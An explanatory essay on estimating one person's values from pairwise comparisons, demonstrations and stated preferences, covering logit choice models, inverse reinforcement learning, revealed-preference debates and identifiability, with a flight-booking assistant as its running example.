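# Pairwise comparisons, demonstrations and stated preferences as evidence of one person's values

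## Three kinds of evidence and the choice model behind them

An analyst or a computer program can estimate what a person values from pairwise comparisons, demonstrations and stated preferences. Psychologists began building measurement scales from comparisons in the 1920s. Economists later used the same mathematics to predict how people travel and shop, and since about 2000 computer scientists have used it to work out what goals a robot or software assistant should pursue. A system that acts for one person, say by booking their flights, needs an estimate of that person's values, and it usually has very little evidence.

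The estimate is a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome or course of action a number for how much the person values it. Economists call this a utility function. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, set out the textbook conditions under which such a function can describe someone. The person must be able to rank any two options, and the rankings must be transitive, so someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk must also prefer tea to milk.

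A system could skip all this and copy what the person did last time, but the person often faces a choice they haven't faced before. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Danish taxes on new cars. These had long been high and had hardly varied, so past behaviour alone could not show what a tax cut would do, but economists could simulate one after estimating what car owners wanted.

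Studies of whole populations have plenty of data. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips. A single traveller might supply a dozen bookings and answer twenty questions. With so little data, an estimate of the traveller's values depends heavily on assumptions about how those values lead to answers and actions, and most of those assumptions are part of one model of choice.

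### A traveller and four flights

Take a traveller who cares about two features of a flight, its price and the hours she spends waiting for a connection. Her reward function is

utility = −(price ÷ $100) − 0.5 × layover hours

An extra $100 lowers a flight's value to her by one unit and an extra hour lowers it by half a unit, so an hour is worth $50 to her. Four flights are available.

| Flight | Price | Layover | Utility |
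|---|---|---|---|
| A | $600 | 1 h | −6.5 |
| B | $450 | 5 h | −7.0 |
| C | $900 | 0 h | −9.0 |
| D | $520 | 3 h | −6.7 |

Flight A suits her best, and D is a close second. Flight C, which costs $300 more than A and saves one hour, is by far the worst. An assistant that books for her can look up prices and layovers, but it has to learn her private weight of 0.5.

She can provide evidence in three forms. In a pairwise comparison, someone shows her two options, A and B, and she says which she prefers. In a demonstration, she does the task herself, for example by booking a trip, and the analyst treats the booking as her choice among everything she could have booked. Computer scientists call inferring a reward function from demonstrations inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). In a direct statement, she describes or rates her preferences, for example by saying she would pay about $50 to avoid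 an hour in an airport.

### Form and stakes

Economists classify the same evidence differently, by whether the choice has real consequences. Stated preference methods, as Hanley and Czajkowski define them, rely on choices that people make in controlled hypothetical settings, while revealed preference methods observe what people do in actual markets. In *Foundations of Stated Preferences Elicitation*, Ben-Akiva, McFadden and Train count both "just asking" people about their tastes and having them choose from hypothetical menus as stated preference work. So when a survey asks a traveller to choose between hypothetical flights A and B, her answer is a pairwise comparison because she picks one of two options. It is also stated preference data because the choice is hypothetical, even though she hasn't described her preferences.

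The overlap causes confusion. Carson and Louviere (2011), in *A Common Nomenclature for Stated Preference Elicitation Approaches*, complain that the terms are so ambiguous, and sometimes contradictory, that readers often cannot tell what researchers did in a study. Treating form and stakes separately removes most of this confusion.

| Form | Nothing hangs on the answer | The answer has consequences |
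|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | A survey asks whether she would take A or B | An assistant offers A and B and books the one she picks |
| Demonstration | She plans an imaginary trip on a mock booking site | She books her own trip with her own money |
| Direct statement | She tells an interviewer that an hour is worth $50 | She gives her assistant a standing rule: pay up to $50 to save an hour |

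Everything in the middle column is stated preference data. An analyst infers a revealed preference from a choice with real consequences for the chooser, so that label fits the comparison and the demonstration on the right. The standing rule fits neither label well, because she is describing her preferences but will also have to live with the result. In practice, the consequences vary in degree. *Revealed and stated preference data* (2025), a set of course slides from Choice Modelling Academy, describes a range from experiments without consequences, through partly consequential experiments and field experiments, to naturally occurring choices that researchers observe.

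The same slides contain a typical hypothetical question: would you fly from Sydney to Melbourne in two hours for $200, or take a high-speed train for four hours at $150? Someone who picks the plane pays $50 more to save two hours, and so values an hour at $25 or more, provided that nothing else about trains and planes matters to them. The analyst can set any prices and times, and can ask about trains that do not exist, but the respondent does not actually spend any money or time.

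### Value plus noise

Suppose someone asks the traveller to compare A and B on ten different days. A has the higher utility, but only by half a unit, so she may well not give the same answer every time. The psychologist Louis Thurstone started from this kind of inconsistency in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), where he considered observers who judge which of two weights is heavier or which of two handwriting samples is better. He argued that the impression an item makes on an observer fluctuates from one occasion to the next, and that the observer reports whichever item makes the stronger impression at that moment.

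A random utility model is the general form of this idea. Each option has a fixed value v, some random noise ε comes on top, and the person picks the option with the highest total. She prefers A to B whenever

v(A) + ε(A) > v(B) + ε(B)

which means that A wins whenever its lead in value exceeds the lead that the noise happens to give B. The probability of that event depends on how the noise is distributed.

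Thurstone assumed Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve. In his simplest case, the noise on each option has the same standard deviation s, and the two noises are independent. Their difference is then also Gaussian, with standard deviation √2 × s, so the probability that A wins is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of (v(A) − v(B)) ÷ (√2 × s). His full law also allows the two noises to have different standard deviations and to be correlated, as when a generous mood raises the judge's opinion of both handwriting samples.

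Most later work uses Gumbel noise instead, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. The probability that a standard Gumbel variable falls below x is exp(−e⁻ˣ), and this odd-looking expression makes the algebra short. Write a for exp(v(A)) and b for exp(v(B)). If A's total comes out at exactly x, then A wins when B's total falls below x, and that has probability exp(−b·e⁻ˣ). The density of A's total at x is a·e⁻ˣ·exp(−a·e⁻ˣ). Multiplying the two gives a·e⁻ˣ·exp(−(a + b)·e⁻ˣ), and summing over every possible x by integration leaves

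P(A over B) = a ÷ (a + b) = exp(v(A)) ÷ (exp(v(A)) + exp(v(B)))

Each additional option contributes another factor of the same kind, which adds a term for that option to the denominator. For any number of options, the result is the logit formula, also known as softmax, in which an option's probability is the exponential of its value divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the options' values.

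The two-option version is older than this derivation. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo, who used it in 1928 to rate chess players, and to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who rediscovered it in 1952 and gave it their names. In 1959, Duncan Luce derived the many-option formula from an axiom about choice, with no mention of noise. The economist Daniel McFadden made the formula a practical tool in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972) by tying each option's value to attributes that an analyst can measure, such as cost and time.

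For one person with little data, McFadden's step matters most. Thurstone assumed that his observer would compare each pair often enough to yield a proportion, but no traveller will answer the same question about A and B a hundred times. Once value depends on price and layover, an answer about any pair of flights is evidence about the same weight, the one the traveller gives to an hour of layover.

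The choice between Gaussian and Gumbel noise makes little difference. With a standard Gumbel variable on each flight, the traveller picks A over B with probability 0.62. Gaussian noise of equal variance gives 0.61. For A against C, where the gap is five times as wide, both models give 0.92. Hamilton and colleagues likewise report that the fitted models are usually very similar. Each kind of noise has a theoretical rationale. If an impression is the average of many small stimuli, its noise tends towards a Gaussian, and if it is the strongest of them, towards a Gumbel in the most common cases. Most users of the logit formula choose it because it has a closed form for any number of options, not because they believe anything so specific about the mind.

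That convenience has a drawback. Under Luce's axiom, the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is on offer. Suppose a partner airline also sells seats on flight A under its own flight number. The formula treats this as a third option of equal value, so the probability that the traveller boards A's plane, by either ticket, rises from 0.62 to 0.77, even though a real traveller would notice that it is the same plane. An analyst who fits the plain formula will misread choices between options that closely resemble one another, as flights often do.

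The meaning of the noise also matters more for a single person than for a market. Thurstone used it to mean inconsistency, and wrote that his law "applies fundamentally to the judgments of a single observer". McFadden recalled in Access Magazine that his early work started from a distribution of tastes across many people. In the economic models that Rawat and Rust survey, the chooser is perfectly consistent, and the noise is the part of her reward that she knows about and the analyst cannot observe. Suppose that the traveller takes flight B because the five-hour stop lets her have lunch with her sister. She has made no mistake, and an assistant that moves her to flight A does her a disservice. If she took B because she misread the layover, she would want A. The formula gives B a probability of 0.38 in both cases, so the assistant cannot use it to tell them apart.

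### One formula, different choice sets

Comparisons and demonstrations look like quite different things, and researchers long had separate methods for them. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that one formula covers both. Whatever the person does, the analyst treats it as a choice c from some set of options, with

P(c) ∝ exp(β · reward(c))

The sign ∝ means "proportional to": dividing by the sum of the same expression over the whole choice set, the options the person is taken to have chosen from, turns it into a probability. This is the logit formula with one addition. The rationality coefficient β says how reliably choices follow value. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the best option wins almost every time. In random utility terms, a high β means little noise. (Choices depend only on the product of β and the reward, so they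 do not fix the scale of either.)

The choice set is the two options on the screen in a comparison, and everything the person could have done in a demonstration. With β = 1, the traveller picks A over B with probability 0.62. When she books for herself from all four flights, she picks A with probability 0.40, D with 0.33, B with 0.24 and C with 0.03. Her values and reliability are the same in both cases, so the lower probability for A comes entirely from the larger choice set. At β = 5, the probability of picking A rises to 0.92 in the comparison and 0.69 in the booking.

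Jeon and colleagues also justify the formula without assuming Gumbel noise. They assume that a person settles for good enough, so her choices fall short of the best option by some fixed amount on average. The formula gives the most random pattern of choice with that average shortfall, and so adds no further assumption about how she chooses. A larger shortfall corresponds to a smaller β. For the traveller with four flights, β = 1 means an average shortfall of 0.27 units, or about $27 a booking, compared with $80 if she picked flights at random. This interpretation of β applies only if noise is read as error.

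To learn from a choice, the analyst uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each candidate reward function according to how probable that candidate made the choice. Suppose an assistant starts with two equally likely candidates, one in which an hour is worth $50 to her and one in which it is worth $20. The first gives a probability of 0.62 to her choosing A over B, and the second gives 0.33. After seeing that choice, the assistant should put a probability of 0.65 on the $50 candidate. Seeing her book A from all four flights also leads to 0.65, so one noisy choice in either form leaves much uncertainty.

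The effect of the choice set is easiest to see when β is very large, so that she always picks the option she values most. Picking A over B then shows that an hour is worth at least $37.50 to her, since she paid $150 more to save four hours. If she books A from all four flights, she also rejects D, which shows that an hour is worth at least $40, and C, which shows that it is worth at most $300.

But the extra information comes from flights that nobody asked her about, and the analyst has to guess that she considered them. Jeon and colleagues point out this risk in any implicit choice set, and Zeng and colleagues list the assumption of a fully known menu as a limitation. A wrong guess can cause a large error. Suppose the booking site showed the traveller only B and C, and she took B. An assistant that believes she saw all four flights will conclude that she turned down D, accepting two more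 hours to save $70, and so values an hour at $35 at most. That rules out the true figure of $50, even though she made no mistake. Such a mismatch between how a person is assumed to produce evidence and how she actually does is called misspecification.

Direct statements need an extra step, because a sentence has no utility of its own. Jeon and colleagues add a grounding function, which links each thing the person might say to the behaviour it stands for. If the traveller says "nothing over $700", flights A, B and D remain, with an average utility of −6.73. If she says "at most an hour's wait", A and C remain, with an average of −7.75. If these were her only two options, the formula at β = 1 gives a probability of 0.73 that she would state the price limit. The instructions she could have given but didn't are also evidence. A robot told not to go into the water could comply by standing still,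 but a person who wanted it to stand still would have said so.

They also treat a reward function that someone writes down as a choice among the reward functions the person might have written, and as probably good for the situations the person had in mind. On that view, "$50 an hour" is strong evidence about ordinary connections and weaker evidence about a night on an airport bench. The formula thus applies to all three kinds of evidence, but each use assumes that what people choose or say reflects what they value, which many philosophers and some economists dispute.

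### Choices that unfold over time

Booking a flight is a single choice, but many demonstrations involve a series of steps. Researchers usually describe these with a Markov decision process. It consists of the states a person can be in, the actions available in each state, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. It is called "Markov" because what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the person got there. For the traveller, one state might be "connection missed", where the actions are waiting and buying a new ticket. A demonstration is a path through the process, called a trajectory.

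At each step the person weighs each action's Q-value, which is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it is likely to lead. Without noise, the best plan prescribes a single action in each state unless actions tie, so the model rules out a person acting differently on two visits to the same state. As Rawat and Rust recount, Rust solved this problem in 1987 by adding Gumbel noise to every action at every step, which gives the logit formula with Q-values in place of rewards. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) compares this with a popular version of IRL that leads to the same choice rule, in which the person has no private noise but receives a bonus for keeping her actions varied. Rawat and Rust see no clear economic reason why people should care about variety for its own sake, but the two accounts can't be told apart from the person's choices because they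 predict the same ones.

Q-values also depend on both what a person wants and what she expects to happen. A traveller who books a forty-minute connection may hate waiting in airports, or she may believe that the first flight is never late.

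## Deciding which values to learn: choices, considered wishes or welfare

Suppose the traveller misses her forty-minute connection and books another like it the next month. An assistant that aims to predict her choices should list tight connections first. But she may also have said that she is tired of sprinting through airports. An assistant that aims to follow her considered wishes, meaning what she would want on reflection and knowing the relevant facts, should then offer longer stops. An assistant could also aim for her welfare, meaning how well her life goes. Neither her bookings nor her complaint settles what is good for her, since she could be wrong about it.

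The logit formula yields a reward function whether the analyst wants to learn a person's choices, considered wishes or welfare, but the numbers mean something different in each case. The analyst therefore has to pick one of these aims before deciding how much weight to give each piece of evidence.

### Samuelson's programme

Economists have often avoided this decision by defining preferences in terms of choices. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed that a shopper who buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another reveals a preference for the bundle she buys, so the economist needs no access to her thoughts. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, trace the programme from Samuelson to work in the 1960s and describe it as constructing utility functions that fit what people buy within their budgets. Such a utility function is a compact record of choices,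 and "she prefers A to B" means only that she takes A when she could have B.

For this to work, her choices must be consistent. If she takes flight A when B is on offer, she must not take B some other day when A is on offer, unless she likes them equally. The analyst must also know which options she had. Random utility models allow for some inconsistency, but they still assume one fixed set of values behind her choices.

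Consistency is hard to check. People like variety, as the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen pointed out in *Rational Fools* (1977), so a single choice may be the wrong unit to examine. Tastes also change, which may be why a booking in June contradicts one in March. Sen knew of very few systematic tests on everyday behaviour. He guessed that a poll of economists would find some who thought the theory impossible to refute, some who thought it refutable but so far unrefuted, and some who thought it plainly false.

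### Reasons that choices conceal

Sen argued in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) that economists who infer preferences only from choices ignore other ways to learn what people prefer, such as asking them. He also argued that they assume too much about what a choice shows, because it may be a compromise among several considerations, and the chooser's own welfare may be only one of them.

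*Rational Fools* develops the point by distinguishing sympathy from commitment. If the traveller flies to see her brother because his loneliness makes her miserable, she acts from sympathy, and the trip makes her feel better too. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, notes that Sen regards such actions as egoistic for this reason. A person acts from commitment when she follows a principle even though she expects to be worse off. Suppose the traveller refuses to fly with an airline that mistreats its staff, and so has a six-hour layover with a competitor. An analyst who doesn't know her principle will conclude that she doesn't mind waiting. In fact she minds a great deal, but she would make the same booking again however long she reflected on it. Her choice is therefore poor evidence of her welfare, but good evidence of her considered wishes once the analyst knows her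 reason.

Commitments and manners can also make sensible choices look inconsistent. Suppose the traveller's employer is paying, and she thinks it rude to take the most expensive flight but otherwise follows her usual trade-off. Offered A at $600 and B at $450, she takes B. Offered A, B and C at $900, she takes A. If the analyst treats both choices as error-free, the first implies that an hour is worth at most $37.50 to her, and the second implies that it is worth at least $37.50. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), Sen concluded that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

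A defender of Samuelson can reply that "A as the most expensive flight" and "A as a mid-priced flight" are different options. That makes her choices consistent, but only because the analyst now knows about her manners. If the analyst may redescribe options freely, no two choices can conflict and the theory makes no predictions.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman makes a different objection, that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. It applies even to people who care only about themselves. Someone who wrongly thinks flight A has sold out will book B even though she prefers A, and an observer who sees only the booking will get her preference backwards. People also have preferences about things they can't choose. The traveller would rather land on time than late, which is useful for an assistant comparing airlines to know, but no booking site lets her choose whether her flight is on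 time.

### What defenders of choice data reply

In *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008), Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argue that economic models should be judged only against data on choices, and that economists should not act as therapists who try to improve people's decisions. This position is reasonable for forecasting how many seats an airline will sell. It is less helpful for designing an assistant, because the assistant has to recommend something and its recommendation will change what the traveller chooses.

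Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, concedes more. She accepts that the analyst must say something about the chooser's mind, but only in describing the options the chooser faces. On this view, the traveller who books the tight connection has chosen "a short wait with no risk", because that is how she sees it, and her preference can still be a pattern in her choices. Thoma's reply saves the theory from Hausman's objection with a modest concession in principle. In practice, the concession matters more for an assistant that knows one person from a dozen bookings, because it will often have to ask her what she thought she was booking.

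Another common objection is that this explanation is circular. If preferring A just means choosing it, then "she chose A because she prefers it" explains nothing. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, answers that an explanation can work by showing that many separate facts fit one pattern. A value of $50 an hour would explain the traveller's bookings in this sense if it accounted for twelve different trips.

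Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel try to base judgements of welfare on choice while accepting that choices conflict. Under their rule, A is better for a person than C only if she never picks C when A is available, whatever the circumstances. The analyst may first discard choices in which the person demonstrably misunderstood her options. If the traveller takes A when the booking site sorts flights by duration and B when it sorts them by price, but never takes C when A is on the list, the rule ranks A above C and leaves A and B unranked. This avoids inferring a preference that her behaviour doesn't support, but it doesn't help an assistant choose between A and B, which is the choice it needs help with. Deciding which choices to discard also requires evidence from outside the choices themselves.

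### Warning signs in the circumstances of a choice

The economists Beshears and colleagues accept much of the critique but still want to use choice data. They distinguish revealed preferences from "normative preferences", which represent a person's actual interests. They name five circumstances in which the two are likely to differ: passive choice, complexity, limited experience, marketing by third parties, and costs and benefits that fall at different times.

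Their clearest evidence concerns passive choice. Four American companies changed the default in their retirement savings plans. When new employees had to sign up, between 25% and 43% had joined after six months. When the company enrolled them automatically and let them opt out, between 86% and 96% were in the plan. Employees had the same options under either rule, so an analyst who treats enrolment as a preference will draw opposite conclusions about similar people. Flight bookings also contain many defaults, such as a pre-ticked insurance box or a list that puts the cheapest fare first.

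Even when people choose actively, the choices they make at different times can reveal contradictory preferences. Beshears and colleagues give the example of a person who gives future gains and losses half the weight of present ones. She can accept a loss of 4 for a gain of 6 one period later. Well in advance, both lie in the future, so the plan is worth −2 + 3 = 1 and she intends to go ahead. When the day comes, the loss counts in full, the plan is worth −4 + 3 = −1, and she backs out. The traveller who books a 6 a.m. departure in April and pays to change it the night before may have the same pattern.

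When people's statements conflict with their choices, the statements are not automatically better evidence of their values. At one company, two-thirds of the employees who answered a survey said they were saving too little. A third of that group planned to save more within two months, and almost none did. A traditional economist would dismiss such statements, but Beshears and colleagues think they deserve some weight because they reveal something about goals, and because it would be odd to infer a person's interests without considering her own view of them. They also suggest using statements to decide which choices to trust. For example, investors who had picked low-fee index funds reported more confidence in their choice than those who had picked expensive funds tracking the same index.

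Several of their other remedies also apply to an assistant with one user. It can make her choose actively by not preselecting an option. It can give more weight to choices she makes after long experience. New credit card holders, for example, paid four times as much in fees as experienced ones, and most of the difference reflected mistakes they later stopped making. The assistant can also model her errors explicitly, but someone must then decide which parts of the model count as errors, and an impossibility theorem shows that her choices alone cannot settle this.

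Most of this evidence comes from personal finance, especially retirement saving, where people decide rarely and learn the results decades later. Someone who flies every month finds out within days whether a layover was bearable, so her bookings are probably a better guide to her interests than her pension choices, at least on routes she knows.

### A user with two selves

Online platforms learn from behaviour on a much larger scale, usually by treating the time a person spends as a sign of what she wants. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) ask what would happen if a platform did this while trying to do what is best for its users. They compare the platform to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after seeing a guest empty it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away.

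Their user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. She scrolls through posts or videos one at a time. After each item there is a probability q that the reflective self still wants more, so on average it wants 1 ÷ (1 − q) items. Each of these is worth v to her, less w, the value of whatever else she could be doing. Each item also has a probability p of hooking the impulsive self, which then moves on to the next item before the reflective self can step in. Once she has had enough, she stays only for as long as items keep hooking her. That adds an average of p ÷ (1 − p) unwanted items, each of which costs her w and gives her nothing. The totals are

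expected session length = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

expected net value = (v − w) ÷ (1 − q) − w × p ÷ (1 − p)

The reflective self can foresee all this, and she stays away if the expected net value of visiting is negative. With v = 2, w = 1 and q = 0.8, she wants five items, and the results depend on p as follows.

| Chance that an item hooks her (p) | Expected items per visit | Expected net value |
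|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

A platform that measures only session length will record steady improvement as p rises, until she deletes her account. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the platform can change only p, the setting with the longest sessions leaves her with a net value of exactly zero. If the platform instead makes its content interesting for longer, raising q to 0.9 with p at zero, she also stays for ten items, but her net value is 10. Sessions of the same length can therefore leave her with the best outcome in this example or with no benefit.

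Better evidence can separate these cases. The platform could ask how long she had meant to stay and estimate p ÷ (1 − p) from the gap between that and her actual session. It could also insert a break and see whether she leaves, or track how often she comes back, because the reflective self decides whether to return. An assistant can likewise give more weight to a fare a traveller chose on Sunday and confirmed on Monday than to one she chose while a countdown clock was running.

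The model is purely theoretical, with no data. Kleinberg and colleagues answer the hardest question, which preferences are the person's actual ones, by assuming that they are the reflective self's. Many people would accept that assumption about eating crisps. But someone who plans every holiday around museums and then happily spends each one on the beach might reasonably say that her plans were the mistake.

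### Engagement and stated wishes on Twitter

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, measured this kind of gap on a real platform. Twitter's ranking algorithm at the time predicted how likely a user was to engage with a tweet in any of ten ways, such as replying or lingering on it for two minutes. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension. They collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had picked for each user, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. Participants saw both sets in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

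On average, people rated the algorithm's tweets 0.06 standard deviations higher than the recent ones, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than recent political ones. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (by 0.24). Earlier experiments at Twitter had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it. The algorithm therefore did well when judged by time spent, but barely better than no algorithm when judged by what people said they wanted.

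The participants were crowd workers, younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the study covered a single point in time. It compared two timelines using averages over many people and did not compare each person's clicks with that person's answers. It therefore shows that engagement can be a misleading signal for ranking one kind of content, but not how often it is misleading about a given individual.

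Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline from the same pool of about twenty tweets per person, using the ten that each user had rated highest. These tweets were less angry and less partisan. But most of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Following users' stated preferences therefore meant showing them less from their opponents. The ratings don't establish whether this is good for users, and quick answers about twenty tweets may not express their considered wishes.

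### Can one number hold a person's values?

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, doubt that preferences are the right thing to learn at all. They call preferences "thin" because a preference records that one option ranks above another but not why. Values such as honesty, health or beauty are "thick", because they combine a description with a judgement. People construct preferences from these values as they need them, so a system that has learned only the preferences may extend them to new situations in ways the person would reject. For example, if the traveller refuses to fly with an airline because she objects to the company, a system that attributes her refusal to a dislike of its planes may book her a hotel that the same company owns.

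They also argue that some values are incommensurable, meaning there is no common scale for measuring how much of one makes up for a loss of another. Their example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security and no political freedom. A person facing this choice may prefer neither option without regarding them as equally good. A reward function cannot represent this, because it assigns each option a number, so either one option scores higher or the two are equal.

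Philosophers often test whether two options are incommensurable by slightly improving one of them. Suppose the traveller cannot decide between flying to a friend's wedding and flying to a job interview on the same day. If she were indifferent, $20 off one ticket would settle it, but it doesn't. She might, however, simply be uncertain which trip is better, and then $20 would not settle it either. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) argues that behaviour alone cannot distinguish incommensurability from indifference and uncertainty, and that adding "these can't be compared" as an answer helps only if people can tell the difference in themselves. It also predicts that developers will keep using preferences because data on behaviour is so abundant. That is a good prediction, but the abundance of data does not show that preferences capture what matters.

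A more direct reply is that thick values can enter a reward function as features, just as price and layover do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that this helps, but object that it still assumes a trade-off between any two values. They add that judging whether an action was "helpful", for example, requires reasoning about another person's goals, whereas a price can simply be looked up. The dispute matters less for the traveller because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues name travel planning, with its trade-off between time and comfort, among the narrow settings where a single reward function is appropriate. It becomes a problem if the assistant also applies her $50 an hour to how she should spend an evening with her children.

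For assistants with a wider remit, they consider aiming at informed preferences, meaning what a person would want if she knew more and thought harder. This works for a traveller whose preference changes when she learns that an airport has no seats, but not for someone whose values change for reasons other than learning, or whose tastes shift because of what the assistant keeps showing her. They therefore propose that a general assistant should follow the ideal of a good assistant, which leaves hard choices to the person and avoids manipulating her. Society would have to agree on what that ideal contains, which would give other people some of the user's authority. They note that the assistant would also still have to learn each user's preferences. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) repeats the complaint that developers substitute preferences for values, and adds that current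 training methods treat those preferences as fixed and the same for everyone.

### Choosing a target and weighing the evidence

The choice of target can change which flight the assistant books. Suppose the traveller's last ten bookings fit a value of $20 an hour for her time, but she says an hour is worth $50 to her. Flight B is the best of the four at $20 an hour, and flight A is the best at $50.

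| Target | Pairwise comparisons | Demonstrations | Direct statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting her choices | Useful if the question resembles a real booking | Most weight, with habits and mistakes left in | Useful only where they improve the forecast |
| Her considered wishes | Strong if she has the facts, has time and faces no default | Strong for familiar, active choices; weak where there are warning signs | Strong on her reasons and on what she wants to change; weaker on exact amounts |
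| Her welfare | Indirect, and only as good as her knowledge of what suits her | Indirect; set aside choices she made on principle at her own expense | Strong on how past trips went; weaker on how future ones will go |

A system that forecasts her bookings should use a figure close to $20 and should not make bookings itself. If the target is her considered wishes, the assistant has to find out why the figures differ. It could show her the ten bookings and ask whether she stands by them. If she says the site listed the cheapest fares first and she never scrolled down, the assistant should mostly disregard the bookings. If she says she was glad to save the money, $20 is the better estimate and her $50 was a guess. If the target is her welfare, the assistant would need to know how she felt after the long layovers and what she did with the savings, and she may not want it to collect that information.

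Considered wishes are the most defensible target for an assistant that acts for one person. An assistant that only predicts her choices will repeat her mistakes, and one that aims directly at her welfare could overrule her on thin evidence. Beshears and colleagues recommend similar restraint to governments, which they compare to doctors who can advise patients but not compel them. They recommend that governments give advice when different measures of a person's interests agree, make it easy to refuse, and withdraw when the measures conflict. When they do conflict, an assistant can show her both A and B and let her pick.

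## What each kind of evidence can identify with unlimited data

If the assistant showed the traveller flights A and B a million times, it would learn almost exactly how often she picks A. It might still not know what an hour of waiting is worth to her, because several reward functions could predict the same frequency. A reward function is identifiable from some kind of evidence if unlimited evidence of that kind leaves only one candidate, and partially identifiable if several remain. These limits also apply when the assistant has only twenty answers, because no method of fitting the answers can remove them.

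Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much the main kinds of demonstration and comparison can reveal about a reward function. They describe each kind by its invariances, the changes to a reward function that leave the data it produces unchanged. For example, adding 10 to the utility of all four flights is an invariance of the traveller's bookings, because she would still book each flight with the same probability. The theorems assume that the person chooses as the analyst's model describes and that the analyst knows the Markov decision process, including how likely each action is to lead to each next state.

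Some ambiguity is harmless. An assistant that only picks among flights can ignore the extra 10, because the same flight has the highest utility under every remaining candidate. The extra 10 matters if the assistant also decides whether she should travel at all, because it raises the utility of every flight but not of staying at home.

### What demonstrations leave open

Suppose first that the traveller never makes a mistake. Her choice of A from all four flights implies that she would pay between $40 and $300 to avoid an hour of layover, and repeating that choice every week for a year doesn't narrow the range. The range depends on the assumption that only price and layover matter to her, at fixed rates. Without that assumption, the analyst could give B, C and D any values below A's.

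Skalse and colleagues prove that, in general, error-free demonstrations cannot rule out any change to the reward function that keeps the same actions best in every state, which they call an optimality-preserving transformation. An assistant can therefore repeat the traveller's best plan, but may not be able to determine what to do when that plan is unavailable. For example, $50 and $200 an hour both fit her bookings, but if flight A sells out, D is the best remaining flight at $50 and C is the best at $200. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that, unless there is only one state with two actions, some pair of reward functions will give the same best plans but rank the others differently.

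A traveller who chooses noisily reveals more, because she sometimes books D, B or even C, and how often she books each depends on how far it falls short of A. Skalse and colleagues show that if the analyst knows β, her choices rule out all but two kinds of change.

The first is potential shaping, which moves reward between the steps of a journey. The analyst assigns each state s a number Φ(s) and changes the reward for every step to

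new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(present state)

where γ is the discount factor. Suppose γ is 0.9, Φ is 2 for being in Frankfurt, and Φ is 0 everywhere else. Flying into Frankfurt now earns an extra 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and flying out costs an extra 2. Seen from home, the cost comes one step later and so also counts as 1.8, which cancels the gain. In Frankfurt itself, every plan for getting out loses the same 2 units, so her choices there don't change either. Her trips therefore cannot show whether she loves arriving in Frankfurt and hates leaving it, or feels nothing about the place.

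The other is S′-redistribution (S′ is the next state), which moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping their average the same. Suppose the traveller makes a tight connection 80% of the time. One candidate reward function gives 0 for making it and −5 for missing it, an average of −1. Another gives −2 for making it and +3 for missing it, which also averages −1. Both predict the same bookings, even though the second implies that she would rather miss her connection than make it.

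Neither change matters if the assistant plans for her in the same environment with the same discount factor. Skalse and Abate prove that all the remaining candidates then rank every plan in the same order.

### What comparisons leave open

Comparisons can reveal more than demonstrations because the analyst chooses what to compare. Skalse and colleagues consider trajectory fragments, which are stretches of a journey of any length, including a single step or none. If the person's answers follow the logit formula with a known β, unlimited comparisons of fragments determine the reward for every step that can occur. At β = 1, for instance, the traveller would choose an hour in an airport over no step at all with probability 0.38. The logarithm of the odds is −0.5, which is her reward for an hour of waiting.

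The result depends on questions like that one, which few people could make sense of. If the analyst uses only comparisons of complete journeys from their starting points, reward can again move between steps without changing the answers. The answers also don't identify the level of reward, because adding the same amount to every journey leaves them unchanged.

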